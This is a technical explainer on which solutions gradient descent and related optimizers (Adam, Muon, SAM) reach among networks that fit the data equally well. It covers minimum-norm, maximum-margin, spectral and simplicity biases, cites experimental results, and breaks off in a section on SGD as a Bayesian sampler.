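# Inductive biases of gradient descent and which solutions training reaches

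## What does it mean for training to prefer one solution to another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output, such as a score for each of ten labels. The parameters start at random values, so the outputs are useless at first. Training searches for better values using a set of examples whose correct answers are already known.

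The loss puts a number on the mismatch between the network's outputs and those answers. It falls to zero, or as near to zero as makes no difference, when every output is right. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which lists for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

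new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient from all 50,000 images for every step would be slow, so in practice the computer estimates it from a small random batch, often of about 128 images, takes the step, and repeats with another batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training on small images often lasts a few hundred epochs.

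Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among examples not used in training. A network with high test accuracy generalizes, which is normally the goal of training.

### One data set, many solutions

Suppose a model with two parameters, a and b, predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ and has one training example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and a correct answer of 2. Every pair with a + b = 2 has zero loss, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−5, 7). For the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, these three pairs predict 1, 2 and −5, and the training example doesn't determine which prediction is right. The same problem occurs in larger models. Each data point adds an equation that the parameters have to satisfy, and when there are more parameters than equations, different solutions can fit the same data. These solutions usually make different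 predictions on new inputs.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the standard demonstration that real networks have this freedom. They trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The network reached 100% training accuracy both times, but its test accuracy was 85.75% when trained with the true labels and 9.78%, about the rate of guessing, when trained with the random ones.

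The same paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, including 10,000 for testing, and each consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If no two images are identical, a two-layer network with 2 × 60,000 + 3,072 = 123,072 weights therefore has a setting of its weights that labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. Another setting has the same training loss but labels all 60,000 images correctly.

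Which solution SGD reaches depends on the data. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical paper about why perfect fits so often predict well, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that the random-label result counts against the idea that SGD never gets near most of these settings and can reach only a small set of simple functions. SGD reached a network that had memorized 50,000 arbitrary labels when the labels required it. A fixed list of reachable functions is therefore not much use, and we have to ask which solution SGD reaches given these data.

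Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that spreads probability over functions and can favour smooth ones, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well. Wilson seems right that the behaviour is not new. But whoever sets up a Gaussian process explicitly chooses its preference among functions, while nobody specified one for SGD, so researchers still need to find out what preference networks have and where it comes from.

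### Bias, restriction and regularization

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. It can be a restriction: a program that can only draw straight lines will never return a parabola. Or it can be a preference, which leaves every function available but favours some of them. Wilson, who calls the second kind a soft inductive bias, illustrates it with a high-order polynomial w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … and a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1, which penalizes the coefficients of higher powers of x more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, countless wavy curves also pass through all the points, but the penalty steers the fit towards the line. The same model can still fit a wavy curve when the data come from one.

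Penalties like Wilson's are a form of regularization, which Sterkenburg and colleagues, following earlier work by Mikhail Belkin and others, distinguish from inductive bias. Regularization trades some fit to the training data for simplicity. With Wilson's penalty, for example, a curve fitted to noisy points will miss a few of them slightly in order to keep the high powers small. Inductive bias, in their narrower sense, selects among solutions that all fit the training data perfectly. A network that reaches zero training error without any penalty has not sacrificed any fit, so an inductive bias in this sense must have selected its solution. That bias is also implicit, since no designer put it there.

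Explicit regularization improved test accuracy modestly in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The network scored 89.05% on the test images when trained with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero), and 85.75% with neither. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022), a survey, draws the usual conclusion that explicit regularization cannot explain deep learning's success.

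### Representable, reachable, best

Saying that training "prefers" one solution to another means only that training reaches it more often. Suppose someone trains the same network a thousand times, each time from new random parameters. If 990 runs end at networks that treat new inputs in one way and ten end at networks that treat them in another, training prefers the first way.

"Solution" can mean either a setting of the parameters that fits the training data or the function that the setting computes. Many settings can compute the same function. For example, swapping two internal units in the same layer of a network, along with all their connections, reorders the parameters but leaves every output unchanged.

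A solution is representable if some setting of the network's parameters computes it, whether or not training finds that setting. It is reachable if training from a usual starting point, within a given budget, is likely to end there. Reachability is a matter of degree and changes with the budget.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed a clear gap between the solutions a network can represent and those training usually reaches. They trained ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD. From random starting points, it reached 100% training accuracy and 84.8% test accuracy, with a variation of about 0.2 points over five runs. They then trained the network on random labels first and used the result as the starting point for training on the true labels. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was only 56.0%.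 The network could therefore represent the poor solution, even though ordinary runs did not end near it.

The word "best" causes a lot of confusion. When people say that training finds the easy solution and not the best one, they could mean three different things, depending on how they measure "best".

If "best" means lowest training loss, the claim is false whenever training reaches zero loss, because no solution has a lower loss. It can be true only where training stalls above zero. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports this in deep image networks that started from very large random weights and increasingly failed to fit even their training data.

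If "best" means most accurate on new data, the claim is true but, taken literally, close to trivial. The 123,072-weight network above has a setting with a perfect test score, and no one expects training to find it. It is more useful to ask whether easily reached solutions tend to be accurate. For ResNet18, the easily reached solution was far better than the alternative that Liu and colleagues constructed, but this isn't guaranteed in general. Classical theory connects the simplicity of a whole class of functions with a small gap between training and test error, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no similar theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function with its accuracy on new data. They also cite work by Damien Teney and others, who argue that the bias of standard networks suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

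The third meaning is what the designer wanted, and even a perfect test score can mislead about this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) observes that a system's behaviour in one setting may be consistent with several goals. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system, in a new setting, can still achieve the intended goal but behaves in line with a different one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts an example from a simple game in which an agent needed keys to open boxes and was rewarded for opening them. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a sound policy. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Test examples of the same kind as the training examples would not have exposed the problem. The training data hardly separated the two goals, so something else decided between them.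 Identifying it would take further evidence, so the example alone doesn't show that "gather keys" was the easier goal to reach.

### Where the preference enters

The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that a family of functions and a learning algorithm may each have their own inductive biases. For a network trained by gradient descent, it helps to divide these biases further into those of the parameter-function map, the starting point and the update rule.

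The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function that the network computes, and some functions can come from far more settings than others. Imagine a toy network that multiplies its input by a × b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Of the 100 possible settings, 19 multiply the input by 0, four multiply it by 12, and only one multiplies it by 49. Even without data or training, a randomly chosen setting is therefore 19 times as likely to multiply the input by 0 as by 49. Real networks might generalize for a similar reason, if the settings that generalize well make up most of the volume of those that fit the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) examine this idea in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. On small image tasks, they found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training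 set grew from 30 images to 600.

The starting point can matter a great deal, as the ResNet18 experiment showed. Liu and colleagues also measured how far the parameters moved, relative to the size of the final parameters. The distance was about 0.95 from a random start and about 0.2 from a network that had memorized random labels, so SGD changed that network just enough to fit the true labels.

Such an adversarial start is artificial, but Das and colleagues got a similar effect by varying only the scale of the initial random weights. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, by SGD with a low learning rate. Training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training to 5,000 epochs left this gap essentially unchanged.

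The update rule, which turns gradients into steps, affects which solution training reaches. In linear models, for example, SGD started at zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) isolates the effect of the rule in networks by holding the starting point fixed. The experiment began at weights with zero training loss but only 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay there, since the gradient is zero for every batch. SGD with random noise added to the labels kept moving and finished within 1% of the test accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start.

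These influences interact, because the update rule determines how much the starting point affects the final solution. In the ResNet-9 experiments, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each parameter separately, cut the spread between initial scales to 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned SGD recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), weight decay and altered copies of the images, reduced the spread to zero and reached 94.2% test accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that altered images and weight decay together nearly eliminated the damage from the bad start, giving 94.2% test accuracy against 94.7% from a random start. The usual verdict on regularization therefore needs qualifying. With a random start, the two measures raised ResNet18's test accuracy by about ten points, from 84.8%. With the bad start, they raised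 it by about 38 points, from 56.0%, and so largely determined what kind of solution training reached.

### The same question in biology

An organism's genotype is its genetic sequence, and its phenotype is the physical form or trait it produces. A mutation is a change in the sequence. Fitness measures how well the bearers of a variant survive and reproduce compared with others. A variant reaches fixation when it has spread to the whole population.

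Selection can act only on variants that mutation has produced, so a population may end up with a form that arises often even though a fitter one is possible. Biologists therefore have to ask how much of an outcome is due to fitness and how much to the rate at which variants appear. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate factors, one for the origin of a variant and one for its fixation. The genotype-phenotype map is biology's counterpart to the parameter-function map, and *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) describes how there too, most genotypes often produce only a small minority of the phenotypes.

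## How does gradient descent choose among solutions that fit equally well?

A model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 2), with a correct answer of 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example, and these pairs form a straight line when w₁ is plotted against w₂. Gradient descent ends at (1, 2) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (3.4, 0.8) if it starts from (3, 0).

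To see why, take squared error as the loss, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Its gradient is

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

The bracket is the current error, a single number that sets the length of the step and whether it goes forwards or backwards. The step always lies along the input (1, 2), so w₂ moves twice as far as w₁, and the weights stay on the line through the starting point in the direction of x. With a learning rate of 0.1, they go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (0.75, 1.5), and each step halves the error. From (3, 0), training can reach only points of the form (3 + c, 2c), and the only one that fits has c = 0.4.

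The steps follow the direction (1, 2), which is at right angles to the line of solutions, so training ends at the solution closest to its start. If it starts at (0, 0), that is also the solution with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²)). The loss contains no term for the norm, so the small norm comes entirely from the starting point and the direction of the steps.

Suppose the true rule is (5, 0), meaning that the answer is five times x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant. The model can represent this rule, which has zero training loss, but training doesn't reach it from either start. For the new input (1, 0), the correct answer is 5, but the two trained models predict 1 and 3.4. Training misses the rule because gradient descent on the one data point never changes 2w₁ − w₂. This quantity is 10 at the true rule, but it stays at 0 on the path from (0, 0) and at 6 on the path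 from (3, 0). Only a start where it is already 10, such as (4, −2), leads to (5, 0).

The same reasoning works with more weights and more examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that those inputs span. If an exact fit exists and the learning rate is small enough, gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model ends at the exact fit closest to the starting weights. If the weights start at zero, this is the minimum-norm fit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues say in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that momentum and random batches don't change where gradient descent ends.

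Weight decay shrinks every part of the weight vector, including the part that the data don't affect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, 2w₁ − w₂ shrinks by 0.1% per step and halves about every 690 steps, so both starting points eventually lead to the same solution. Das and colleagues found something similar in the ResNet-9 experiments. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy varied by 23.8 percentage points across initial scales without weight decay, and by 0.3 points with it.

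### The widest margin

Classification networks usually train on a different loss. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the label times the model's output. The model's label is correct when u is positive, and the loss keeps falling as u grows but never reaches zero. If a linear model can label every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable. Once it does so, doubling all the weights doubles every u and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weight vector, and many directions label every training example correctly.

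Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the weight direction with the largest margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. For example, a dataset might have two positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and two negative ones at (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). Weights in the direction (1, 0) classify all four correctly with a margin of 0.5. Weights in the direction (1, 1) also classify all four correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so gradient descent tends towards (1, 1).

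The exponential in the loss produces this result. An example with u = 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as one with u = 10. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary supply almost all of the gradient, and each step moves the boundary away from them. In the theorem, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a u of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The proof requires separable data, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, and a small fixed learning rate. It holds from any starting point, unlike the minimum-norm result, because a finite start becomes negligible next to weights that grow without limit.

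Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the remaining distance. This could explain why continuing to train often helps even after the model classifies every training example correctly.

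Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, as the theory predicts, because growing weights make the remaining wrong predictions more confident. These results fit the theory, but a 0.2-point drop in error is weak evidence that a growing margin is what makes deep networks generalize.

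For deep networks, the paper's theorem covers only the training of a single layer while the others stay fixed, and only once the hidden units have stopped switching on and off. Later proofs, by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li and by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, cover training all the layers together, but they show only that the weights tend towards a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Several directions can meet those conditions, and some may not have the largest margin.

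### One pattern at a time

Depth changes which solution gradient descent reaches, even when the extra layers don't let the network compute any new functions. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so two layers computing VUx are equivalent to a single layer with the matrix W = VU. But training adjusts V and U separately, which makes the network learn in a particular order.

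A singular value decomposition splits the relation between inputs and correct answers into separate patterns. Each pattern links one direction among the inputs to one direction among the outputs, and its singular value s measures its strength. Suppose the first layer carries a pattern with weight a and the second with weight b, so that the network reproduces it with strength σ = ab. The gradient for a contains b as a factor and the gradient for b contains a. If training moves in very small steps, da/dt = b(s − σ) and db/dt = a(s − σ), where time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With a = b this gives

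dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

While σ is small, it grows slowly. It then speeds up, and levels off as it approaches the pattern's strength s. Starting from σ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is 99% learned at t = 5.75. By then a pattern of strength 0.1 has reached only 3% of its final value, and it doesn't reach 99% until t = 46. The time to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting value of σ.

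Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set out the proof for whole matrices. It assumes squared error, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and tiny starting weights that already line up with the patterns. Small weights tend to line up with the patterns early in training anyway, which makes the last assumption less artificial. The network learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first, and each one adds one to the rank of W, which is the number of patterns it contains. Between these increases, the loss plateaus while the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss can still fall in some directions.

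If a few strong patterns are enough to fit the data, training can finish before weaker ones have grown, and W keeps a low rank even though nothing in the loss penalizes a high one. Researchers have found it hard to prove this in general. According to Soudry and colleagues, Suriya Gunasekar and others conjectured that gradient descent on two such factors ends at the fit with the smallest sum of singular values. Gunasekar's group limited the conjecture to infinitely small starting weights and steps, and could not characterize the bias otherwise.

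### The neural tangent kernel

For a nonlinear network, we can follow the outputs instead of the weights. Let f be the list of outputs on all the training examples, and let J be the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each parameter. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by −η·Jᵀg, where η is the learning rate. A small change in the parameters changes the outputs by approximately J times that change. Putting the two together gives

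change in outputs ≈ −η·K·g, where K = JJᵀ

K is the neural tangent kernel. It has one row and one column for each training example. The entry for examples i and j measures how much a step that raises the output on i also raises the output on j. In the two-weight model with one example, K is the single number 1² + 2² = 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is the halving seen earlier.

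With squared error, g is simply the list of current errors. Suppose also that K stays fixed. We can then split the errors along the eigenvectors of K, which are combinations of examples that K rescales without mixing. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ, and each part of the error shrinks on its own:

error at time t = initial error × exp(−λt)

Each part of the error falls to 1% of its initial size when λt = ln 100, or about 4.6. This happens at about t = 4.6 for the part with λ = 1 and t = 460 for the part with λ = 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.1, those times correspond to about 46 and 4,600 steps.

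For example, suppose two very similar images each have a kernel entry of 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other. The average of their outputs then has an eigenvalue of 1.99, and the difference has an eigenvalue of 0.01. The network gets the average right by about t = 2.3, but if the images have different labels, it takes until t = 460 to tell them apart.

Inputs that lie close together usually have similar gradients, so functions that change slowly across inputs tend to have large eigenvalues, and functions that oscillate rapidly tend to have small ones. Training therefore tends to fit the smooth, low-frequency part of the data first, which is called spectral bias. This helps when the signal is smooth and the noise is not, but hurts when the signal is in the fine detail. Which solutions training reaches also depends on how long it runs. A run that stops at t = 10 has removed practically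 all of the error along λ = 1 but only about 10% of the error along λ = 0.01, so it doesn't reach a solution that depends on the λ = 0.01 part, even though the model can represent one. Spectral bias comes from the architecture and the starting weights as well as the update rule, because the eigenvalues depend on them too.

K stays exactly fixed in a linear model and nearly fixed in an extremely wide network with suitably scaled weights, where each weight hardly moves. In ordinary networks, K changes because the hidden units come to respond to different things in the input, which is called feature learning. In the two-layer linear network, the eigenvalue for a pattern is a² + b², or 2σ, which rises from 0.002 to 2 during training for a pattern of strength 1. If it had stayed at 0.002, the error would have taken until t = 2,300 to fall to 1%, instead of t = 5.75. A fixed kernel would also have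 given patterns of strength 1 and 0.1 the same rate, since both start at 0.002, but the stronger one finishes in an eighth of the time. The kernel equation still holds at each small step if we use the current K, but we can't predict the order of learning from the starting kernel because K comes to depend on the correct answers too.

### Adam and the sign of the gradient

These results are for gradient descent and can fail for other optimizers, even with the same model, data and loss. In the earlier case of a single example with x = (1, 2), an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry moves both weights by the same amount at each step. Its path from (0, 0) runs along (1, 1) and, if the steps shrink towards the end, stops at (1.67, 1.67). This solution fits the example as well as (1, 2) does. Its norm is slightly larger, but its largest weight is smaller.

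Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and its later steps rescale each entry by a running average of past gradients. On separable data with a linear model, Adam tends towards a maximum-margin solution, with the margin measured relative to the size of the largest weight alone. Soudry and colleagues found that, on a stretched version of their small data set, Adam still had not reached gradient descent's maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

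*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. In the data it studies, one class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends. The paper proves that gradient descent turns every hidden unit to the horizontal direction and so learns a straight boundary, while sign descent turns the units to three directions and learns a bent one. The proofs assume unlimited data in two dimensions, fixed output weights, clusters of equal spread and a simplified linear loss.

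With a finite sample, the usual loss and full Adam, the boundaries had the same shapes, but Adam improved test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The gains were much larger on data with a simple feature that was misleading at test time. In one task, digits had a coloured patch that matched the label in training, but the colours were swapped for the test. In another, each image showed a digit, which matched the label 95% of the time, above a photograph of a car or truck, which always matched it. The third task used strings of binary features.

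| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with the patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a vehicle, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Binary features | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Refitting only the last layer of the SGD network raised its accuracy on the worst group from 0.8% to 71.0%, so the earlier layers had learned a good deal about the vehicles that the original last layer wasn't using. Vasudeva and colleagues caution that richer features are not always an advantage, and that a preference for simple ones can help when the test data resemble the training data.

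### Muon and the loss of order

Muon is a newer optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. It sets every non-zero singular value of the gradient matrix to 1, so the update moves equally far along each corresponding singular direction. In practice, Muon approximates this calculation and adds momentum. Theorists study the exact version without momentum, which is called spectral gradient descent.

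In the two-layer linear network, spectral gradient descent makes every pattern grow as t² until it reaches its final strength s. The time a pattern takes is therefore proportional to √s, rather than 1/s as under ordinary gradient descent. A pattern of strength 0.1 is complete at t = 0.32 and one of strength 1 at t = 1, whereas ordinary gradient descent completes the stronger pattern long before the weaker one. This change removes the plateaus, which accounts for much of Muon's speed, but it also removes the stage at which the network contains only the strongest patterns.

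This can help when weak patterns matter. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, 2025) analysed a linear model on three classes that made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. Under gradient descent, the part of the model tied to each class approaches its target exponentially, at rates of 0.625, 0.425 and 0.325 in their example, so the rarest class takes nearly twice as long as the most common. Spectral gradient descent moves all three at the same speed. Both methods reach the same solution, so in this model the choice of optimizer affects the result only if training stops early. The researchers also trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 times as many images in the common classes as in the rare ones. Muon did better on the rare classes, especially early in training, and about equally well on the common ones.

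Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks in which learning all directions at the same speed does harm. Their routing task has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network has to turn each number into the same output vector whatever the source and destination. Every signal passes through a shared 64 × 64 matrix. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-destination pairings, and both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted those 14 perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the other 35 pairings, and its shared matrix had a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs. The spectral network did poorly on those 35 pairings, and its matrix used many more directions.

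In this case, the choice of optimizer alone determined which of two solutions with the same training loss the network reached. A pathway through the network that many pairings share receives gradient from all of them, so under SGD it grows faster than a pathway used by only one. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by rescaling the update.

A task with handwritten digits gave a more mixed result. Each training image had one bright pixel whose position also revealed the label. The network trained with SGD relied on the digit for longer than the one trained with Muon. When the digit and pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD on images without the pixel. This helps to reconcile the findings with Adam's success on the coloured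 patches, since whether a preference for the strongest pattern helps or hurts depends on whether that pattern is the one the designer wants the network to learn.

Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. With a skip of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2. They trained it on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on a skip of −2. The network trained with SGD predicted the new skip nearly as well as the skip of 2, while the networks trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay) did poorly. Four ways of introducing the skips gradually did not help Muon. Switching on the weights of an AdamW network a few at a time did help, which supports the idea that order matters, but success depended heavily on the learning rate.

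The result is fragile, however. SGD lost its advantage when the team replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss. The advantage also disappeared when they added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, when they added a transformer's ordinary feed-forward layers, or when they reduced the rank of the attention heads from 12 to 8 or 4.

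### Sharpness-aware minimization

An optimizer can also rule out a solution because the weights can't stay there. Suppose the weights are a distance d from a minimum, along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies d by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the distance halves. With a curvature of 25, d is multiplied by −1.5, so the weights overshoot further each time and leave, even if the minimum has zero loss. Gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η.

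Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights, then uses it to update the current weights. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) shows that near a minimum this raises the effective curvature from λ to λ + cλ², where c grows with the distance uphill. With c = 0.1, for example, a curvature of 15 becomes 37.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, a minimum is stable only if the effective curvature is below 20, so gradient descent could stay at this minimum but SAM could not.

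With random batches, stability also depends on whether different examples curve the loss in the same directions. Chang and Khanna constructed a family of networks that all fit the rule "multiply the first two inputs" and have equal total curvature, but use different numbers of inputs. Their bound on this overlap between examples halves with each extra input a network uses, so networks that use fewer inputs are more stable at the same learning rate. In the theory, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) strengthens this bias toward networks that use fewer inputs.

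The measurements support the claim about flatness better than the claim about simplicity. In a small two-layer network, total curvature fell from 52.0 with SGD to 29.1 with the strongest SAM setting. The number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance in the learned features was 6.17 with SGD, 6.2 with the weakest SAM setting and 5.6 with the strongest. The coherence measure, which the theory links to stable solutions, fell by half under the strongest SAM setting, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SAM favours solutions with high coherence. The analysis is also local, so it can show which minima training can stay at, but not which one it will reach from a random start.

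### How far this is from a transformer

Of these proofs, Dragutinović and colleagues' analysis of linear attention, which builds on work by Yedi Zhang and others, comes closest to covering a transformer. An attention head combines information from different positions in a sequence. In their model, one layer of heads receives a series of worked examples and must apply the same linear rule to a new input. From small starting weights, gradient descent trains one head at a time, while spectral gradient descent trains them all at once. The model omits the softmax function that normally weights the positions, has no feed-forward layers, restricts each head to rank one and uses squared error. Layer normalization, feed-forward layers and cross-entropy are standard in language models, and each was enough to remove SGD's advantage on the circle task.

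The premise that several solutions fit the data perfectly also fails for large language models. The next word in a text is often uncertain, so the training loss doesn't reach zero, and developers stop when the budget runs out. For such runs, results about the order and speed of learning are more relevant than theorems about where training would end given unlimited time. Most of the exact results also concern plain gradient descent, but Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with SGD because of its instabilities. Developers instead use Adam and its variants or, as with DeepSeek-V4, Muon. The theory for these optimizers covers simplified versions on small models.

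## Does the preference come from the network or from gradient descent?

A network can favour some functions over others before training, as the toy network that multiplies its input by a × b did. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) found the same kind of imbalance in real networks and argued, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, that it is the main reason trained networks predict well. If so, the update rule only adjusts a preference the network already had.

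### Functions from random weights

Their smallest network has seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. Every input and output is either 0 or 1. The inputs can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers checked that the network can compute almost all of them. They then drew random weights up to ten billion times, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time.

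If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some came up again and again. The probability of the function in rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r)

By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of the draws, more than 10³⁶ times its share if all functions were equally likely. But the draws are still spread over many functions, since the thousand most common together account for only about 8%. The formula is an extrapolation for the rarest functions, which no sample could reach.

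Every high-probability function had low complexity by a Lempel-Ziv measure, which estimates how much a program could shorten a string by reusing earlier parts. For example, a string of 128 zeros has very low complexity, while a record of 128 coin tosses usually has high complexity. The results were similar when the researchers instead measured the length of the shortest logical formula for each function. In a larger image network, the more probable labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were also simpler, in that fewer images lay close to the boundary between the two labels.

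### Why frequent functions are simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) approximates the length in bits of the shortest description of f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, increasing K(f) by ten bits lowers the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of about 1,000.

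The bound comes from an argument about codes. Anyone who knows the rule that turns weights into functions can calculate how probable each function is and give the most probable functions the shortest code words. A function with probability P needs a code word of about log₂(1/P) bits, so one that turns up once in 1,000 draws can be described in about ten bits, plus the fixed length of the rule's description. If that description is short, the function can't be very complex.

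Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that a network is biased. A network that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy the bound. Only measurements can show that the probabilities are unequal. If they are, the bound implies that the frequent functions are simple.

How simple an untrained network's functions are depends on its architecture. Pakman and colleagues summarize two studies of this bias towards simple functions. In 2024, Damien Teney and others reported that most possible weights give an untrained network a function of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. In 2025, Chris Mingard and others weakened the bias by moving networks towards a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs can get unrelated outputs. These networks generalized worse. This is better evidence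 than a correlation because the researchers changed the bias directly, but gradient descent can also have more trouble training chaotic networks.

A bias towards simple functions helps when the true function is simple. In principle, a network could be trained by drawing random weights until it fits every training example. If random weights compute the true function once in a million draws, this search takes at most a million draws on average, so it effectively chooses among a million candidates. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 200 random examples with a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion. The chance that any such function fits all 200 examples in a million draws is therefore below one in 1,000. If the true function came up only once in 10³⁸ draws, keeping that chance below one in 1,000 would take about 900 examples.

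Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related theorem to calculate upper bounds on the error of networks trained on 10,000 images in two classes. For MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%. The calculation assumes that SGD picks more or less at random among the weights that fit the data, which needs separate evidence.

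### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it when data arrive. Here the hypotheses are functions, and each function's starting probability is how often random weights compute it. The update discards every function that gets a training example wrong and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Training by guesswork draws from exactly the resulting distribution.

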